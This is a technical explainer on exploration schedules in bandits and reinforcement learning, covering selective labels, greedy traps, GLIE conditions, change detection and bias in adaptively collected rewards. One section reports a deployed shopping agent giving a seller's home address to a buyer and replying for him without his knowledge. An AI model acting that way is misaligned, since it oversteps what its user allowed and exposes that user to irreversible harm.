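# Decaying exploration and the accuracy of what deployed agents believe about actions they do not take

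## What an agent learns about actions it does not take

An agent that learns from experience sees the results of the actions it takes and gets no direct evidence about the others. For example, a filter for card payments computes a fraud score for each payment and then allows or blocks it. If the filter allows the payment, the company learns within weeks or months whether the cardholder disputes the charge. If the filter blocks it, the company's records don't show whether the buyer was a thief or an ordinary customer. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes this gap at the payments company Stripe.

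Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, and it occurs wherever a decision screens people in or out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. A defendant in jail cannot skip the trial or commit a new crime in the community, so past decisions to detain hide the outcomes that courts want a risk score to predict. Similarly, lenders never find out whether the applicants they turned away would have repaid.

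A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each situation, and it may be partly random. The payment filter's policy, for example, might be to block every payment that scores above 50 and allow the rest. *Reward* is a number measuring how well an action turned out. Suppose the company earns $3 on an honest payment, loses $100 on a fraudulent one, and earns nothing on a blocked one. The *action value* is the expected total reward from taking a given action in a given situation and following a stated policy afterwards. If one in a hundred payments of some kind is fraudulent, and allowing one has no effect on later payments, then the value of allowing it is 0.99 × $3 − 0.01 × $100, or $1.97, and the value of blocking it is zero.

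The filter has only an estimate, not the figure of $1.97 itself. The *greedy action* is the action with the highest current estimate. An *untaken action* is an available action that the current policy never or almost never chooses, such as allowing a payment that scores 95. *Forced exploration* means choosing a non-greedy action at random to gain information, not for its expected reward. For example, the filter might allow one in every hundred payments that it would otherwise block. The *propensity* of an action is the probability with which the system chose it at a given moment. For those payments, the propensity is 0.01 for allowing and 0.99 for blocking.

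### The greedy agent that abandons the better action

Suppose the filter starts receiving a new kind of payment, say orders from newly opened shops, and always takes the greedy action, using the average reward so far as its estimate. It has no data yet, so it allows the first payment. Allowing is the better action, worth $1.97 per payment on average. But if the first payment is fraudulent, the average reward from allowing is −$100, which is worse than zero, so the filter blocks every later payment. Because it never allows another one, its estimate stays at −$100, based on a single observation.

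The first payment has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being fraudulent, but a fraud soon afterwards has the same effect. Thirty-three honest payments bring in $99, so one fraud anywhere among the first 34 payments pulls the running average below zero. The chance of this is 1 − 0.99³⁴, so about 29 per cent of such filters would permanently refuse a profitable line of business.

Overrating an action tends to get corrected. If the filter overrates allowing payments, it allows them, the losses come in, and the average falls. But when a greedy agent underrates an action, it stops taking that action and so stops collecting the data that would expose the error. Over time, the errors that remain in its estimates are mostly good actions that look bad.

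The standard mathematical setting for this is the *multi-armed bandit*, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions ("arms", after slot machines) and sees only the reward of the one it picked. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) present the textbook failure with just two actions, each tried once at the start and each giving a reward of 0 or 1. If the better action returns 0 and the worse one returns 1, the greedy agent never picks the better one again. The worse action's average then drifts down towards its true level, but its first success keeps it above zero, while the better action's average stays at zero. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) proves that, with any number of actions, if exactly one succeeds on its first try, the greedy agent picks that one from then on.

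If the true success rates are 0.9 and 0.1, the probability that the better action fails on its first try and the worse one succeeds is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. There is an 81 per cent chance that the better action succeeds and the worse one fails, after which the agent always chooses the better action. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) uses an example with the same odds in a partial defence of greedy choice. The defence is that when there are very many actions and enough of them are good, an agent that drops some good ones by accident still finds others.

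Slivkins and colleagues work out when the trap exists in general. Their central concept is a *decoy*, a possible but false account of the rewards that makes an inferior action look best and is exactly right about that action's reward. An agent that has settled on the decoy keeps receiving the reward it predicts, so nothing it observes contradicts the false account. In the payment example, "allowing these orders loses $5 a time" is a decoy because it is false and makes blocking look like the best action, while the reward it predicts for blocking, zero, is correct.

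Slivkins and colleagues prove that if a decoy exists and the agent starts with one sample of each action, the greedy agent has a positive probability of staying on the decoy's action forever. Its expected *regret*, the total reward it forgoes compared with always taking the best action, therefore grows at least in proportion to time. If no decoy exists, regret grows only logarithmically. For example, there is no decoy when the average rewards of two actions sum to a known figure, because learning about one reveals the other.

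The theorem guarantees only that the probability of getting stuck is above zero, and that probability may be very small. Greedy agents can also do well when the situations they meet vary enough, because the variation leads them to take different actions without deliberate exploration. This holds for some problems where reward depends linearly on features of the situation. But for ordinary bandits with linear rewards, or with rewards that vary smoothly from one action to the next, greedy agents fail on almost all problem instances.

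More data of the same kind does not help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows this with a deliberately extreme example, restated here in terms of lending. Every applicant would repay. Nine in ten have a feature x = −1, and the rest have x = 1. The lender estimates the chance of repayment as 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where θ is between 0 and some maximum B, and lends whenever θx is at least zero. For any positive θ, it lends only to the applicants with x = 1. They all repay, so each retraining on the observed loans favours the largest θ available, which improves the fit to those loans but worsens the estimates for the rejected applicants. If B is large, the estimated chance of repayment at θ = B is close to 1 for the accepted applicants, which is correct, and close to 0 for the rejected applicants, all of whom would have repaid. If the lender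 could see whether every applicant would repay, the best permitted value would be θ = 0, which gives everyone an estimated chance of one half.

### Three questions about an untaken action

"What would happen if the filter allowed this payment?" can mean several things, and the answers can differ enough to reverse the decision.

The company's archive shows what happened when the action was taken in the past, but the payments that went through had been selected. Suppose a clerk used to phone buyers before releasing doubtful orders, held back the ones that sounded wrong, and kept no record of the calls. The released orders might then show a fraud rate of 0.5 per cent, when the rate among all doubtful orders is 1 per cent.

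Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, describe a serious case of this in the screening of calls to child welfare hotlines. A call worker wants to know how likely a bad outcome is if nobody investigates the family. A model trained on all past calls instead estimates how likely a bad outcome is given whatever the agency did at the time. Where investigations helped in the past, the records show few bad outcomes, so the model underestimates the danger of leaving such families alone. Looking only at the calls that nobody investigated does not solve the problem. Workers were more likely to open an investigation when the alleged perpetrator had a history of abuse, so the uninvestigated calls differ from calls in general.

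Forced exploration measures what would happen if the agent took the action now, at random. A random draw does not depend on anybody's reasons, recorded or not, so the orders it releases are a fair sample of all orders of that kind. With enough of them, the company would find the true rate of 1 per cent.

A random trial can correctly measure the value of an action taken occasionally without showing what would happen if the agent chose it deliberately. Fraudsters probe filters. They gain little from a filter that releases one doubtful order in a hundred, but they can exploit one that reliably lets through orders from new shops. If they do, and the fraud rate rises to 5 per cent, the agent loses $2.15 on each of these orders it allows, even though a sound random trial found a gain of $1.97.

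The theory of *performative prediction* studies models that change the population they predict. Valdrighi and colleagues write J(φ, θ) for the average loss of model θ on the population that appears when model φ is in use. An experiment under the present filter φ gives information about J(φ, θ), but whether to switch to θ depends on J(θ, θ). The two are equal if nobody reacts to the switch, but no amount of random testing under the old filter can check whether people will react.

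### Agents that send email and spend money

Payment filters choose between two actions, and a wrong choice usually costs a known sum. Some widely used agents can choose from far more actions. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots, assistants that can browse the web, send emails and make purchases for users, have been open to subscribers who pay $20 a month since 2 December 2026.

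*An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse sell a computer keyboard for him. By Robb's account, Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer his home address, and answered "Yep, I'm here!" when the buyer turned up late at night, all without his knowledge. Robb and the buyer made peace afterwards, but no later action could undo the disclosure of his address.

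Selective labels apply here too. A record of that sale shows what followed from giving out the address, but not what would have followed from asking Robb first. Occasionally trying the other action would supply the missing evidence, but this looks much worse when the other action discloses the address. Asking for permission limits the harm but also leaves some evidence missing. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price drop on a recent purchase and starts a refund request once the user approves. If the user declines, nobody learns whether the shop would have paid, just as nobody learns how a blocked payment would have turned out.

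The consequences of a bad estimate also fall on someone other than the company that built the agent. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) reports that Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what Muse does. Meta called the mishaps in that report isolated incidents.

### Counterfactual calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* when stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) gives the example of patients whom a model assigns a 17 per cent risk. If the model is calibrated, the outcome occurs in roughly 17 per cent of them. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's calibration by recording whether it rains each day and, after enough days, comparing the forecasts with the record.

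Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that if an event happens half the time, a forecaster who always says "50 per cent" is perfectly calibrated but helps no one.

*Counterfactual calibration* is agreement between the estimated value of an untaken action, with its stated uncertainty, and what would happen if the agent took it. For the filter, it means that among blocked payments with an estimated 80 per cent chance of fraud, about 80 per cent would have proved fraudulent had they gone through. The term comes from medical statistics. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) compares the average risk that a model predicts under a stated treatment strategy with the proportion of patients who would have had the outcome under that strategy, first overall and then within groups of similar predicted risk. Coston and colleagues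 express the condition for a band of scores between r₁ and r₂:

E[ Y⁰ | r₁ ≤ ŝ(X) ≤ r₂ ] ≈ (r₁ + r₂)/2

Here ŝ(X) is the score the model gives a case with features X, and Y⁰ is the outcome the case would have under a chosen baseline decision, such as not investigating. Ordinary calibration uses the same formula with Y, the recorded outcome, in place of Y⁰. Calibration for Y⁰ cannot be checked by counting outcomes, because Y⁰ is missing for every case that received a different decision.

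A model can pass the ordinary check but fail the counterfactual one. The filter's scores may be perfect on the payments it allows and badly wrong on the payments it blocks, but the ordinary check counts only the allowed payments. The reverse also happens. Coston and colleagues note that a model that correctly predicts what happens without an investigation will look poor when an evaluator scores it against the records, because its predictions appear wrong in the cases where an investigation helped.

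For action values, the stated uncertainty matters as much as the estimate. If an agent attaches a 90 per cent interval to each value, about nine in ten of those intervals should contain the true value. The filter that stopped at −$100 after one fraud is badly miscalibrated if it reports that figure as certain. A range from −$100 to $3 would contain the true value but be too wide to be informative, and the greedy rule would still block every order. Good calibration does not by itself lead to good choices, but it shows which estimates rest on almost no evidence.

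A claim of counterfactual calibration also has to specify how the agent comes to take the action. An estimate of 1 per cent fraud on orders from new shops is correct if the agent releases them at random, but the rate would be 5 per cent if it released them all.

The classical way for an agent to get evidence about actions it would not otherwise take is forced exploration, on a schedule that makes random tries ever rarer but never ends them. The conditions for such a schedule are known as GLIE ("greedy in the limit with infinite exploration"). The agent can also get evidence from logs of past decisions, simulators, and people it can ask, or it can do without the evidence and rank doubtful actions by a cautious lower bound on their value. Each method has drawbacks. For example, random releases let some fraud through, an email sent at random cannot be unsent, and a simulator or an adviser can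 be wrong. A method is worth using only if keeping the estimates accurate matters more than its drawbacks.

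## Exploration that shrinks towards zero but never stops

The payment filter that blocks every order from a new shop after one early fraud can correct a mistaken estimate only by releasing some of those orders. If the estimate was right, each release loses money. A natural compromise is to release many doubtful orders early and fewer later. An *exploration schedule* is the rule that sets the probability of forced exploration over time, and it is hard to know how fast that probability can shrink before the agent stops learning.

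### The GLIE conditions

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, gave the standard answer. Their setting is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state, and the chances of each outcome depend only on the current state and action. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ below 1. A policy is GLIE if it meets two conditions:

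- *Infinite exploration*: in every state that the agent visits infinitely often, it takes every action infinitely often.
- *Greedy in the limit*: as time goes on, the agent's policy becomes greedy with respect to its current estimates, with probability 1.

Singh and colleagues give two schedules that satisfy both infinite exploration and greed in the limit. Always taking the greedy action generally violates the first condition, and choosing at random forever violates the second.

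One is a form of *epsilon-greedy* exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. Here ε = c/n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state s so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. Each state has its own counter, so an agent that rarely explores in familiar states still explores heavily when it reaches a new one.

The other is *Boltzmann exploration*, which makes an action more likely the higher its estimated value Q(s, a):

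Pr(a | s) = exp(β(s) Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β(s) Q(s, b)), with β(s) = ln n(s) / C(s)

Here C(s) is the gap between the highest and lowest estimates in that state. When β is small the choice is nearly random, and as β grows the policy approaches the greedy one. The logarithm makes β grow slowly enough that the agent never stops trying any action. After n visits, the action with the lowest estimate is 1/n times as likely as the greedy one. An action with an estimate halfway between them is 1/√n times as likely as the greedy one, so after 10,000 visits the agent picks it a hundred times as often as the action with the lowest estimate. With only two actions this advantage disappears, and the rule gives the action with the lower estimate a probability of 1/(n + 1) whatever the size of the gap.

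### What the theorem guarantees

GLIE describes how an agent chooses actions. To get a guarantee about its estimates, one also has to specify how it updates them. Two common rules, Q-learning and SARSA, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action and move it part of the way towards a target after each step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α × target

The step size α is between 0 and 1. If the agent receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the targets are

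SARSA: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)

where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. (SARSA is named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action.) Suppose the best action in the next state is worth $10 and the other one −$10, and that the agent picks the bad one a tenth of the time because it is exploring. Ignoring discounting, SARSA credits that state with $8 on average, while Q-learning credits it with $10. Both figures are correct answers to different questions. An agent that will go on exploring can expect $8, and an agent that will act optimally from then on can expect $10.

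This is why Q-learning needs only infinite exploration for its values to converge to the optimal ones. They would converge even if the agent acted at random forever. SARSA's estimates include the cost of the agent's own random choices, so they can reach the optimal values only if the probability of those choices goes to zero. Singh and colleagues prove that under a GLIE policy, and some further assumptions, SARSA's estimates converge to the optimal action values and its policy converges to an optimal policy. They write SARSA's target as Q-learning's target plus a correction, γ[Q(s′, a′) − max_b Q(s′, b)], which is zero whenever the agent acts greedily, so the expected correction goes to zero as the agent becomes greedy. With Q-learning, a GLIE policy also makes the agent's behaviour converge to the optimum along with its estimates.

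The further assumptions limit where the theorem applies.

The problem must have finitely many states and actions, so that the agent can try every combination repeatedly. An assistant that writes emails will almost never face the same state and choose the same text twice.

In a lookup table, each combination of state and action has its own entry, and updating one entry doesn't change the others. A neural network uses the same parameters for many combinations, so data about the actions an agent takes can change its estimates for actions it doesn't take.

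Rawson and Balan (2022), in *Convergence Guarantees for Deep Epsilon Greedy Policy Learning*, prove a partial counterpart for neural networks, for problems where each situation is drawn independently of past actions. The result requires a network that can fit the rewards, because more exploration doesn't correct a model that can't represent them. In their experiment, the agent had to choose the largest of five handwritten digits. A network with three convolutional layers approached the best possible reward, but one with a single hidden layer did not, although both explored on the same schedule.

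*The step sizes must shrink at the right speed.* For each state and action, the step sizes must have an infinite sum, and their squares must have a finite sum. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions, and when there are no later rewards, they make the estimate a plain average of the rewards received. If the steps shrink too fast, the estimate never loses all of its initial error. With steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of that error remains. If the steps stay constant, the estimate keeps fluctuating with each new reward.

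*Every state is reachable from every other.* Without this assumption, the agent might leave a state for good after a few visits, and the infinite exploration condition applies only to states that the agent visits infinitely often. The assumption also rules out irreversible errors.

Finally, the rewards must have finite variance. These conditions are sufficient for convergence, but agents sometimes succeed without meeting them. Singh and colleagues list greedy learners that did very well, including the best backgammon program of the time and systems for scheduling space shuttle work and controlling lifts.

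They also prove a result for *persistent exploration*, where the probability of exploring stays above a fixed positive floor. If the agent chooses actions by rank, for example taking the top-ranked action 95 per cent of the time and the other one 5 per cent, SARSA converges to the best policy available under that restriction. That policy can differ from the ordinary optimum, as they show with a three-state example. They call the result somewhat self-contradictory because the step sizes still have to shrink to zero, so in the limit the agent keeps exploring but learns nothing from what it finds.

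### Why a positive probability is not enough

Infinite exploration depends on the exploration probabilities having an infinite sum. Teaching material often substitutes a simpler rule, that the probability should stay positive and tend to zero. This rule is too weak because the sum can still be finite.

Suppose the filter releases an order it would otherwise block with probability 0.5/t at decision t, as it would if it explored with probability 1/t and then picked one of its two actions at random. A second filter uses 0.5/t² instead. Both probabilities are always positive and tend to zero. But 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to only about 1.64, so even if the second filter runs forever, it will release an average of only 0.82 such orders, and there is a 36 per cent chance that it will never release one.

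The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, because 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. The *Borel–Cantelli lemma* relates sums of probabilities to the number of events that happen. If the probabilities of a series of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen. If the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many happen. An agent's choices are not independent, since the result of one try affects what it does later, so Singh and colleagues use an extended version of the lemma, which replaces each probability with the probability given everything that has happened so far.

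Rawson and Balan consider schedules of the form 1/tᵖ. The agent collects an unlimited number of samples if p is at or below 1. If p is above 1, it collects finitely many and its estimates generally do not converge, which Rawson and Balan call starvation.

Practitioners often use schedules that fail this test. Perkins, Escobar and Green (2025), in *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay*, restate the GLIE conditions and then describe exponential decay, ε = βᵗ, as one of the most common schedules, although its sum is finite. With β = 0.9999, their best value for balancing a pole on a moving cart, the agent can expect about 10,000 random draws in total, and fewer than 0.5 after step 100,000. When β was too small, the agent got stuck in a poor solution. Perkins et al. also tested a linear schedule that reaches zero at step 25,000. A schedule of the 1/t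 type did best on average, but results varied a lot between runs, and the same schedule did very badly with a different method of replaying past experience.

Whether the exploration probabilities sum to infinity makes little difference in a training run that ends after a fixed number of steps. It matters more for an agent that keeps learning in use, because if the sum is finite, the agent will eventually stop for good trying actions it does not otherwise take.

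### Seven tries in a million decisions

An infinite sum can grow extremely slowly. With a probability of 0.5/t, the expected number of tries of the untaken action by decision T is

0.5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) ≈ 0.5 × (ln T + 0.577)

For a million decisions, this comes to 7.2 tries. Just over half of them, 3.7, fall within the first thousand decisions. The second million adds about 0.35 of a try.

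The filter whose average is stuck at −$100 after one fraud shows how little this is. It needs at least 34 honest orders before the average rises above zero and it starts allowing such orders again. On this schedule, the expected number of tries reaches 34 after roughly 2 × 10²⁹ decisions. The filter is certain to correct its mistake eventually, but this would take far longer than any company will last.

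A classical lower bound by Lai and Robbins (1985) gives a rough idea of how many times an agent should try each inferior action. It applies to agents whose regret grows slowly on every problem of a given kind, not just on one that suits them. Over a long run of T decisions, such an agent must take each inferior action at least about (ln T) / D times. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which here measures how easily the action's results can be told apart from those it would give if it were just good enough to be the best.

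Suppose that 5 per cent of the orders from new shops are fraudulent, so that blocking them is right. Allowing would break even at a fraud rate of 3/103, or 2.9 per cent, and so

D = 0.05 ln(0.05/0.029) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.971) ≈ 0.0064

Since ln 1,000,000 is 13.8, the bound comes to about 2,200 releases in a million decisions. The bound strictly holds only as T grows without limit, but the schedule's 7.2 releases are about three hundred times too few. The number of releases grows logarithmically, as it should, but the constant is far too small.

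At a fraud rate of 5 per cent, each release loses $2.15 on average, so 2,200 releases cost about $4,700 and seven cost $15. But if the fraud rate is really 1 per cent, a filter that wrongly keeps blocking forgoes $1.97 on nearly every order, or almost $2 million over a million decisions.

Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, prove a related lower bound for rewards that can change over time. When the rewards do not change, this bound also grows as the logarithm of T. Both bounds are logarithmic because the agent must do well on every problem. An agent could have less regret on one problem by never taking the inferior action, but it would then do terribly on a problem where that action was the better one.

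Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) showed that epsilon-greedy exploration can achieve logarithmic regret. For K actions with rewards between 0 and 1, they set the exploration probability to cK/(d²t), capped at 1, where d is a lower bound on the gap between the best action and the next best, and c is a constant that should be above 5 for their guarantee. In the payment example rewards span $103, so a gap of $2.15 gives d = 0.021. Even with c = 5, the filter would act entirely at random for the first 23,000 decisions and release about 55,000 orders at random in the first million, about 25 times the Lai–Robbins figure. The agent also has to know d in advance, although the gap is one of the things it is trying to learn. Algorithms such as UCB, which pick the action that could plausibly have the highest value given the data so far, get logarithmic regret without knowing the gap.

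Rawson and Balan arrive at a much slower decay. Among schedules of the form 1/tᵖ, they find that p = 1/3 makes their upper bound on the loss at each step shrink fastest. With two actions, an agent following this schedule would try the untaken action about 7,500 times in a million decisions. The bound accounts for a neural network's prediction error, but a different schedule may be best for a particular problem.

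An agent whose only goal is reward may do best to stop exploring completely, which violates infinite exploration. *Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates this with a student who guesses the digits of π for money. Longer answers earn more if correct and cost more if wrong. If rewards are bounded and later ones are discounted, then once it is best for the student to repeat the digits already known, it stays best on every later day, because repeating them teaches the student nothing new.

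They construct an environment with infinitely many actions and unbounded rewards, where there is always something more valuable to discover. They prove that an agent in this environment is not optimal if it ever stops exploring or if it always explores. They conjecture that the best probability of exploring approaches a positive value as the time horizon grows. For one choice of their parameters, that value would be one half.

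Learning the values of all actions therefore requires infinite exploration, which the goal of maximising reward does not always justify. A company needs some further reason to want accurate estimates for blocked payments, such as the possibility that the fraud rate will change.

### When the world changes

The discussion so far has assumed that rewards stay the same. Singh and colleagues note that decaying exploration loses its ability to adapt as it fades, whereas persistent exploration keeps that ability but never settles on the best actions. A short calculation shows how much of the ability to adapt is lost.

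Let c/t be the probability that the agent tries the untaken action at decision t. The chance that it makes no try after decision t up to decision T is

(1 − c/(t+1)) × (1 − c/(t+2)) × … × (1 − c/T) ≈ exp(−c ln(T/t)) = (t/T)ᶜ

The approximation replaces each factor 1 − x with e⁻ˣ, which is accurate when x is small, and replaces the sum of 1/s from t+1 to T with ln(T/t). With c = 0.5, the chance falls to one half when T = 4t. So if the fraud rate among orders from new shops drops just after decision one million, the median time of the next release is decision four million, and there is a one in ten chance that it comes after decision 100 million. For any c up to 1, the average wait is infinite, even though the next try is certain to come.

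If an agent tries an action with a constant probability of 0.001, the chance that it never tries the action in n decisions is 0.999ⁿ. This chance falls to one half after about 693 decisions, no matter how many decisions the agent has already made. The 0.5/t schedule explores more than this only during the first 500 decisions.

| Probability of trying the untaken action at decision t | Expected tries in the first million decisions | Median wait for the next try after a million decisions |
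|---|---|---|
| 0.5/t² | 0.8 | most likely no further try |
| 0.5 × 0.9999ᵗ | 5,000 | almost certainly no further try |
| 0.5/t | 7.2 | 3 million decisions |
| 0.5/t^(1/3) | 7,500 | about 140 decisions |
| 0.001 throughout | 1,000 | 693 decisions |

Exponential decay produces hundreds of times as many tries in the first million decisions as 0.5/t, but they all come early, so they cannot reveal a later change. If the fraud rate stays at 5 per cent, the constant rate loses $2,150 in every million decisions, while 0.5/t loses about $15 in the first million and less than a dollar in the second.

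One more try is also rarely enough to correct an estimate. An agent that averages all its data weights old and new observations equally, so it has to detect that something changed and then discard or discount the old ones.

Researchers study this problem with *piecewise-stationary bandits*, where the rewards stay fixed for a while and then change abruptly at unknown times. Many methods combine an ordinary bandit algorithm with a change detector, a statistical test that compares older and newer rewards from the same action. When the detector raises an alarm, the agent throws away its data and starts again.

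Huang and colleagues explain why such a detector needs forced exploration. A good ordinary algorithm takes an inferior action only about log T times in T decisions. The detectors they analyse also need about log T observations to spot a change reliably. An inferior action that has become the best one may therefore stay unnoticed for a time proportional to the whole run, and the agent's regret grows in proportion too. Their remedy is to force each of the A actions at regular intervals, for a fraction of decisions equal to

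α₀ √(k A log T / T)

where k is one plus the number of alarms so far and α₀ is a constant. For two actions, a million decisions and α₀ = 1, this starts at 0.5 per cent, so the agent tries each action about once every 380 decisions. The rate goes up after each alarm, as the evidence mounts that the world is changeable. Their upper bound on regret for this method is within a factor of about √(log T) of the best that any method can guarantee. They report that their simulations also support the need for forced exploration.

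An agent can also explore less over time and still adapt to changes, if the decay restarts. In *Diminishing Exploration*, Li, Hsieh and Huang (2024) gradually reduce exploration after each alarm from a change detector and restore its initial rate at the next alarm. In the simplest case, with two actions and the scaling constant set to 1, the agent tries both actions in a short session that starts 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on (the square numbers) decisions after the alarm. After a million decisions without another alarm, it has held 1,000 sessions, as many as a constant rate of 0.001 would give, and the next session is about 2,000 decisions away. With suitable detectors, the method has close to the best possible regret without knowing in advance how many changes there will be, whereas choosing the best constant rate requires that number. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless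 Bandits* (2026) extends the same schedule to actions whose state keeps changing even when the agent does not take them.

The most recent results are in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026). When there are too many actions to try them all, the agent's forced exploration covers only a small set, chosen so that any sufficiently large change affects at least one action in the set. For example, if the rewards of a hundred actions depend linearly on ten features, the agent can explore ten well-chosen actions instead of all hundred.

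They then compared two ways of allocating the forced tries in simulations with linear rewards. One goes through the set in a fixed order. The other tries every action in the set once per block and uses the remaining tries on those whose recent rewards show the strongest signs of a change. In runs of a million decisions with an average of 15.7 changes, the fixed order detected 13.1 changes with an average delay of 7,482 decisions. The adaptive rule detected 13.9 with an average delay of 3,288, and its regret was 13 per cent lower. In runs of 50,000 decisions, the adaptive rule again detected changes sooner, after an average of 1,030 decisions instead of 1,624, but the two rules had nearly the same regret.

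So even with exploration designed to detect changes, the agent missed more than a tenth of them, and after each of the others it relied on outdated estimates for thousands of decisions. The delays are averages over detected changes only. The theoretical guarantees also assume that changes are large enough to detect and far enough apart. For a million decisions, Huang and colleagues' condition requires changes to be on the order of several thousand decisions apart, although their simulations suggest that the method still works when changes are somewhat closer together.

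It is less clear how this framework applies to gradual drift. In Gerogiannis and colleagues' tests, detecting changes and restarting did better than steadily discounting old data when the drift was slow. When it was fast, discounting did better in two of the three kinds of problem they tried.

Long-run guarantees can also be uninformative for runs of realistic length. Huang and colleagues report that MASTER, a well-known general method for changing environments, has a detection test that cannot trigger in runs shorter than 143 billion steps. Gerogiannis and colleagues add that a recently discovered error invalidates the published proof of MASTER's regret bound.

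An agent can detect some changes without forced exploration. If the best action gets worse, the agent sees this in the rewards it is already collecting. Forced exploration matters when another action improves while the rewards from the previously best action stay the same, because the agent's ordinary experience then doesn't show the change.

*Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) studies a controller that has to hold a system's output steady. An ideal controller leaves only random noise in the output, so the controller can detect a change in the system from any extra variation, without experimenting. The payment filter has no such signal, because blocking an order earns zero both before and after the fraud rate falls.

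Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out a further limit in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, whose main theorem concerns agents that explore until something destroys or incapacitates them. A 1/t schedule may miss events that occur at exponentially growing intervals. Suppose an action pays off only at decisions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the agent cannot tell these decisions from any others. Its chances of exploring at them are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, so over its whole life it will explore at such a decision only once on average. A slower schedule of 1/√t raises this to about 2.4. Cohen and colleagues note that a schedule with slower decay can still miss even rarer events. For any schedule that tends to zero, one can choose moments so far apart that the chances of exploring at them have a finite sum.

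If the agent could recognise these moments as a separate state, the c/n(s) schedule would give them their own counter and the problem would disappear. Without that, a constant rate of 0.001 still satisfies infinite exploration, because the moments recur infinitely often and the chance of exploring at each one stays the same. But the agent would need a thousand such moments on average to explore at one of them, and the thousandth comes at decision 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

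## How accurate the estimates of rarely taken actions are

With a schedule of 0.5/t, the payment filter's estimate for orders from new shops converges to the true value, but after a million decisions it is based on about seven tries. A company that uses the estimate needs to know how far off it may be when it does so.

Suppose many identical filters run side by side on different orders. The *bias* is the difference between the average of their estimates and the true value. The *variance* measures how widely their estimates scatter, and its square root, the *standard error*, is the typical size of that scatter, in the estimate's units. *Coverage* is the share of filters whose stated interval contains the true value.

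An unbiased estimate can still have a very unreliable confidence interval. Suppose the filter releases seven orders at random when the true fraud rate is 1 per cent, so that allowing an order is worth $1.97 on average. The average of the seven outcomes is an unbiased estimate of that value, but there is a 93 per cent chance that all seven orders are honest. Every outcome is then $3, and with no spread in the outcomes, the textbook 95 per cent interval (the average plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors) shrinks to the single point $3. The interval therefore misses the true value at least 93 times in 100, instead of the intended 5.

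An exact method for proportions avoids this. With seven honest orders, it gives 95 per cent confidence that the fraud rate is below about 35 per cent, which puts the value of allowing an order between −$33 and $3. This range is reliable, but it doesn't help the company decide.

This failure comes from having few tries and would happen in any small sample. Another problem with learning agents is that the number of times they try an action depends on how the earlier tries turned out.

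### Why the averages come out too low

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that under two conditions the average observed reward of every action is, in expectation, at or below its true mean. The conditions concern how the agent picks its next action:

- *Exploit*: hold fixed the data on all other actions, the agent's random draws, and the number of times it has tried action k. If the agent would pick k when k's average is low, it would also pick k when k's average is higher.
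- *Independence of irrelevant options*: if the agent does not pick k, the rewards it has seen from k have no influence on which of the other actions it picks.

The bias is zero only if the number of times the agent tries an action does not depend on that action's own results. With two actions, as in the payment filter, the Exploit condition alone is enough for the theorem to hold. Nie and colleagues show that the theorem covers greedy choice, epsilon-greedy choice and common optimistic algorithms.

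Their smallest example has three rounds and two actions, each of which can succeed or fail. The agent tries each action once, then repeats the one with the better result, picking action 1 if they tie. If both true success rates are 0.5, the four possible pairs of first results are equally likely.

| First result of action 1 | First result of action 2 | Action tried in round three | Expected final average of action 1 |
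|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The mean of the last column is 0.4375, which is 0.0625 below the truth. When action 1 starts with a success, it always gets another try, which on average pulls its score back towards 0.5. When it starts with a failure and its rival succeeds, it gets no further try and its score stays at zero. For success rates μ₁ and μ₂, the general formulas are

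bias of action 1 = −½ μ₁(1 − μ₁) μ₂

bias of action 2 = −½ μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁)

With both rates at 0.5, action 2 also has a bias of −0.0625, so the agent underrates both actions. The better action can have the larger bias. With rates of 0.9 and 0.8, the bias is −0.036 for the better action and −0.008 for the other.

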